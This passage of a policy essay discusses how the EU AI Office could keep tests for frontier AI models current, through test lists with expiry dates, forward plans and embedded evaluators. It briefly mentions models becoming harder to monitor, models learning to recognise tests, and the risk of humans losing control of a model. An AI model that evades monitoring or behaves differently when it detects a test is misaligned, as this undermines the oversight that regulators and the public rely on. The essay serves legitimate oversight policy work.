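The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, including questions about Article 55 for developers of the riskiest models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Answers to such questions show which tests a company uses. Judging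 whether those tests are good enough requires a standard, and the AI Office has not published one for particular methods.

### A fixed cycle and partial reviews

According to the European Commission, the AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. A deadline like this at least makes the Code less likely to be forgotten the way the 2001 industrial cooling BREF was. The AI Office also has only one Code, with three chapters, to keep current, while the Seville bureau has 34 documents.

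But a review need not lead to a revision, and nothing happens if it is late. The first Code came out more than two months after its deadline, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. A much shorter cycle would also exhaust the participants. Drafting the first version involved more than 1,400 people, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, and if the AI Office repeated that every year, the same experts would be drafting almost constantly. A fixed cycle suits the Code's general requirements but is too slow for a list of tests.

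Partial reviews would help more. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the AI Office could revise the tests for cyber-attacks and loss of control without changing those for the other two risks. This would take perhaps a few dozen specialists, and the European Commission has already said the AI Office may propose a streamlined process.

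In emissions law, it is unclear how a partial review would affect permits. The effect of a partial review would be simpler for AI, because each developer would apply the revised tests in its next six-monthly report and before releasing any new model.

Elicitation affects every test, so an outdated rule on it would spoil the results for all four risks. The old BREFs on matters common to several sectors cause the same problem across those sectors. The AI Office should probably revise any shared rules on elicitation first and most often.

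### A centre that publishes findings between revisions

INCITE reports on new industrial techniques without waiting for a BREF review. Parts of an AI equivalent already exist. The AI Office publishes reports such as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which presents the results of a workshop. Uuk reported that the office also briefed its advisory forum in November 2026 on recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The year before, the drafting experts had complained that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work.

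A finding from such a centre could have more effect than one from INCITE, because INCITE's findings do not change any permits. Under the Code, developers must update a model's risk report if a development "materially" improves the state of the art in evaluation. If a centre published evidence that a new cyber test detects abilities that older tests miss, every signatory that relied on the older tests would have reason to update its report. The AI Office could bring about these updates without amending the Code.

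The centre would have to handle tests more carefully than INCITE handles techniques, because most of the tasks need to stay private. It could publish the method, the results and a few sample tasks, and give the full set only to qualified evaluators. Most of its information would also come from organisations that build tests and might want the EU to recommend those tests. INCITE already has to correct for the same supplier bias.

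INCITE's maturity threshold, which normally requires a demonstration in realistic conditions, would not work for AI tests. It would exclude a test for a newly discovered risk because the test is new. Many new AI tests have been tried only once, on a handful of models, and by the time several laboratories had used such a test routinely, models might already solve most of it.

The Code has a better basis for selecting tests. A test should give accurate results in its own setting, those results should provide evidence about behaviour in other settings, and others should be able to reproduce them. A test can meet or fail these conditions whether it is three months or ten years old. The centre could list promising tests early and label the evidence behind each, much as INCITE distinguishes measured figures from expected ones.

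### A duty to run the best achievable test

Emissions law now requires operators to show the best performance their plant can achieve. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to run the strongest evaluation it reasonably can and to justify anything weaker. This rule doesn't depend on any list, so it keeps working when a list is out of date. The Code already comes close to it by requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, match the tools that likely misusers would have, and record why they chose each method.

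Incentives make it hard to apply. In an invented example, a developer decides that a model needs costly safeguards once it can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Its own team gets the model to solve 35, but an outside evaluator with better tools gets it to solve 55. Without the outside evaluator, the developer would gain from its mediocre test. It would avoid the safeguards and look honest, because nobody would know that 35 was too low. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it has to accept the score of 55 or explain what was wrong with the outside test.

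A cement works has the same advantage over its regulator. Unlike that regulator, the AI Office also has no published range with a strict end to compare results with. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper by GovAI researchers, found that developers have considerable discretion and that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. An authority can't easily say that a developer could have done better if no two developers report results in the same form.

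A common reporting format would therefore help considerably with this duty, and it would go out of date slowly. The Code already requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which helps an outsider see whether a model failed a task or merely lacked the right tool. It also requires outside evaluators in most cases, unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, organisations including The Future Society argued that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check test results itself.

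### Trial periods and forward plans

Under the emissions rules, a plant can exceed its usual limits for up to 30 months while it tests a new technique. AI developers need such permission less, because a new test does not harm the public and can usually run alongside the old one. The Code also recognises innovative methods that produce equal or better safety.

A trial period makes sense where the old test is very expensive. A developer might use a faster simulation instead of a laboratory trial with novices for one model, on condition that it sends the AI Office the results even if the simulation fails. Six months would be a sensible maximum, since the next risk report is due by then. A company might ask to replace the test it expects to fail, so the AI Office could refuse permission to replace any test that has recently given a worrying result.

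Each EU country must have an AI "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting for trying out AI systems, by August 2027. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) argues that technical sandboxes are the foundation for regulators' learning under the AI Act. They could show which tests work in particular applications. But they are national schemes, so their lessons would still have to reach the AI Office, which supervises the models that Article 55 covers.

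Forward plans are more useful for AI than for factories. Transformation plans cover the period to 2050, and operators may never have to write them. The Code's equivalents cover the next 6 to 12 months. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and describe in general terms how they expect to develop the current model over the next six months.

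This gives test designers time to prepare. Writing and timing long tasks takes thousands of hours, so evaluators who first learn of a new ability when a model comes out are too late. The estimates go to the AI Office, and the public versions may leave out commercially sensitive details. The office could combine the companies' estimates and publish only the range. If most developers expected to reach a higher tier for cyber-attacks within nine months, evaluators would know what to build, and the AI Office would know which partial review to start.

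Like the factories' plans, these plans are indicative, and the Code allows for changes to them. Forecasts in this field are often wrong, so nobody should postpone a test because a company predicted that its model would not need it yet.

### One possible design, with dates

The most useful parts of the process could form three layers. The first would be a set of principles that change slowly, such as good elicitation, honest reporting of uncertainty and independent evaluators. Article 55 is the binding rule, and the Code explains it. The second would be a list of accepted tests, which the AI Office would revise every four months. The third would be an expiry date for every test on the list.

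An accepted test would expire after 12 months unless evaluators showed that it still worked. It would expire early if it could no longer measure the best models. One possible trigger for early expiry is a 95 per cent confidence interval that is too wide. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top was more than 12 times the bottom. If the limit had been 10 times, METR's task set would have expired in early March 2026, two months before METR warned that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable. However, a good limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and this one would wrongly retire a small test that had always been imprecise.

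Once a test expired, a developer could no longer use it as evidence that a model was safe, but if the model did something dangerous in the test, that result would still count.

The example below follows a test for hacking ability, called test A, and its replacement, test B.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | AI Office completes its review of the Code, which sets the principles and the procedure for the list |
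| 1 October 2027 | First list includes test A until 1 October 2028 |
| 1 December 2027 | Evaluators submit test B in time for the second list |
| 1 February 2028 | Second list includes test B as provisional |
| April 2028 | A new model solves nearly all of test A, which expires early |
| 1 June 2028 | Third list makes test B the accepted test |
| 1 December 2028 | Last developers report results from test B for models already on the market |
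| July 2029 | Next review of the principles |

Submissions would close two months before each list. A test that just missed one closing date would have to wait four months for the next, then two months for the AI Office to check it. Models already on the market would follow within another six:

longest wait = (until submissions close) + (checking) + (until the next report) = 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 months

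New models would have to use the test as soon as it was listed, so the longest wait for them would be six months, compared with 16 years in the equivalent calculation for industrial emissions. Time horizons would still grow about threefold in six months at METR's rate, so the list would always lag somewhat. The duty to run the best achievable test would have to cover that gap.

Sometimes a test will expire before a replacement is ready. The Code already requires developers to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests, so an expired test should mean a larger margin, for example stronger safeguards or access for fewer users. Banning every new model until a replacement is written would be excessive, and letting developers continue unchanged would make the expiry pointless.

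The design would need little new law. The experts who drafted the Code wanted the AI Office to supplement it with continuous guidance, and the Code requires readers to interpret it in line with such guidance. The list could therefore begin as guidance. Developers could use another test if they showed it was at least as good, which is also how the techniques in BAT conclusions work.

With five tests for each of the four risks, the AI Office would have 20 renewals a year, or about seven for each list. Checking a test properly could take several people weeks, so a unit of 36 could probably manage this workload only with help from outside evaluators.

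### Is fast updating fair?

Updating a list every four months can't involve 1,400 people. Companies with large policy teams would follow each round, while a small civil society group might manage one a year. Environmental groups already struggle to keep up with BREF reviews that last for years, and a faster process would make this harder.

The fast process should decide only questions that are mostly technical, such as whether test B measures hacking ability better than test A. How much added risk of a cyber-attack Europeans should tolerate is a political question, so it belongs in the slow review. That review has good reason to concentrate on acceptable risk, because the Code currently lets each developer define and justify its own risk tiers. If the AI Office used a test update to change the acceptable level of risk, critics of the fast process would be right.

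Legal certainty matters less for AI evaluations than for factories. A company that buys a catalyst wants to use it for decades, while an evaluation takes weeks. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer could still suffer if a new list appeared just before a release. The rules would solve this by letting the developer finish, under the old list, any evaluation begun no more than about two months before the new list appeared.

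A more serious problem is that a few experts could capture the process. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and some of them design tests, work inside AI companies and advise governments. An evaluator would prefer a list containing its own tests. AI companies employ many of the other specialists. The AI Office could require contributors to declare such interests, publish the reasons for each decision and record dissent, as BREFs do. It would still depend on a small group of experts, at least until it hired more technical staff.

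Delay also does harm. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was already reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A poor test on the list wastes some weeks of developers' work, and the next revision can remove it. A missing test may let a dangerous model onto the market. The Commission can order a recall, but that does little once people have downloaded the model to their own computers. Mistakes in test methods are therefore usually easier to undo when they come from a fast process than from a slow one.

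### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI evaluations could also rely less on documents that go out of date. In an "embedded evaluation", independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and records over an extended period, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

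An embedded evaluator can stay more current than any document because it doesn't have to wait for a list. If a model has learned to recognise a test, the evaluator can change the test the same week. The evaluator can also examine unreleased models that the company uses internally, and may hear about a new training method before anyone outside could design a test for it.

However, METR works under an agreement with the company it examines, and the company could presumably decline to renew it if relations soured. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but those examiners work for a public authority and have legal powers. Redactions can also remove what readers most need, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

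Results from different laboratories would also be hard to compare, because the evaluators choose different tests and have different access. A developer with no embedded evaluators would face no equivalent scrutiny. Even evaluators who knew a developer well would need a standard to judge whether it complied, just as an inspector who lived in a steelworks would still need an emission limit.

Embedded evaluators and a list of tests could make up for each other's weaknesses. The list gives evaluators a common minimum set of tests, so some results are comparable between companies. Evaluators are the first to see when a listed test stops working. They could tell the AI Office in confidence, which would let it retire the test months earlier, but their agreements with companies would have to allow such reports.

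The AI Office is now working on the terms and plans an online workshop in January 2027 on qualifications, access and transparency. The European Commission asks, among other things, on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. When outside researchers study a model after its release, the Code already bars the company, normally, from delaying their findings by more than 30 business days. Applying the same limit to embedded evaluators would be a simple start.
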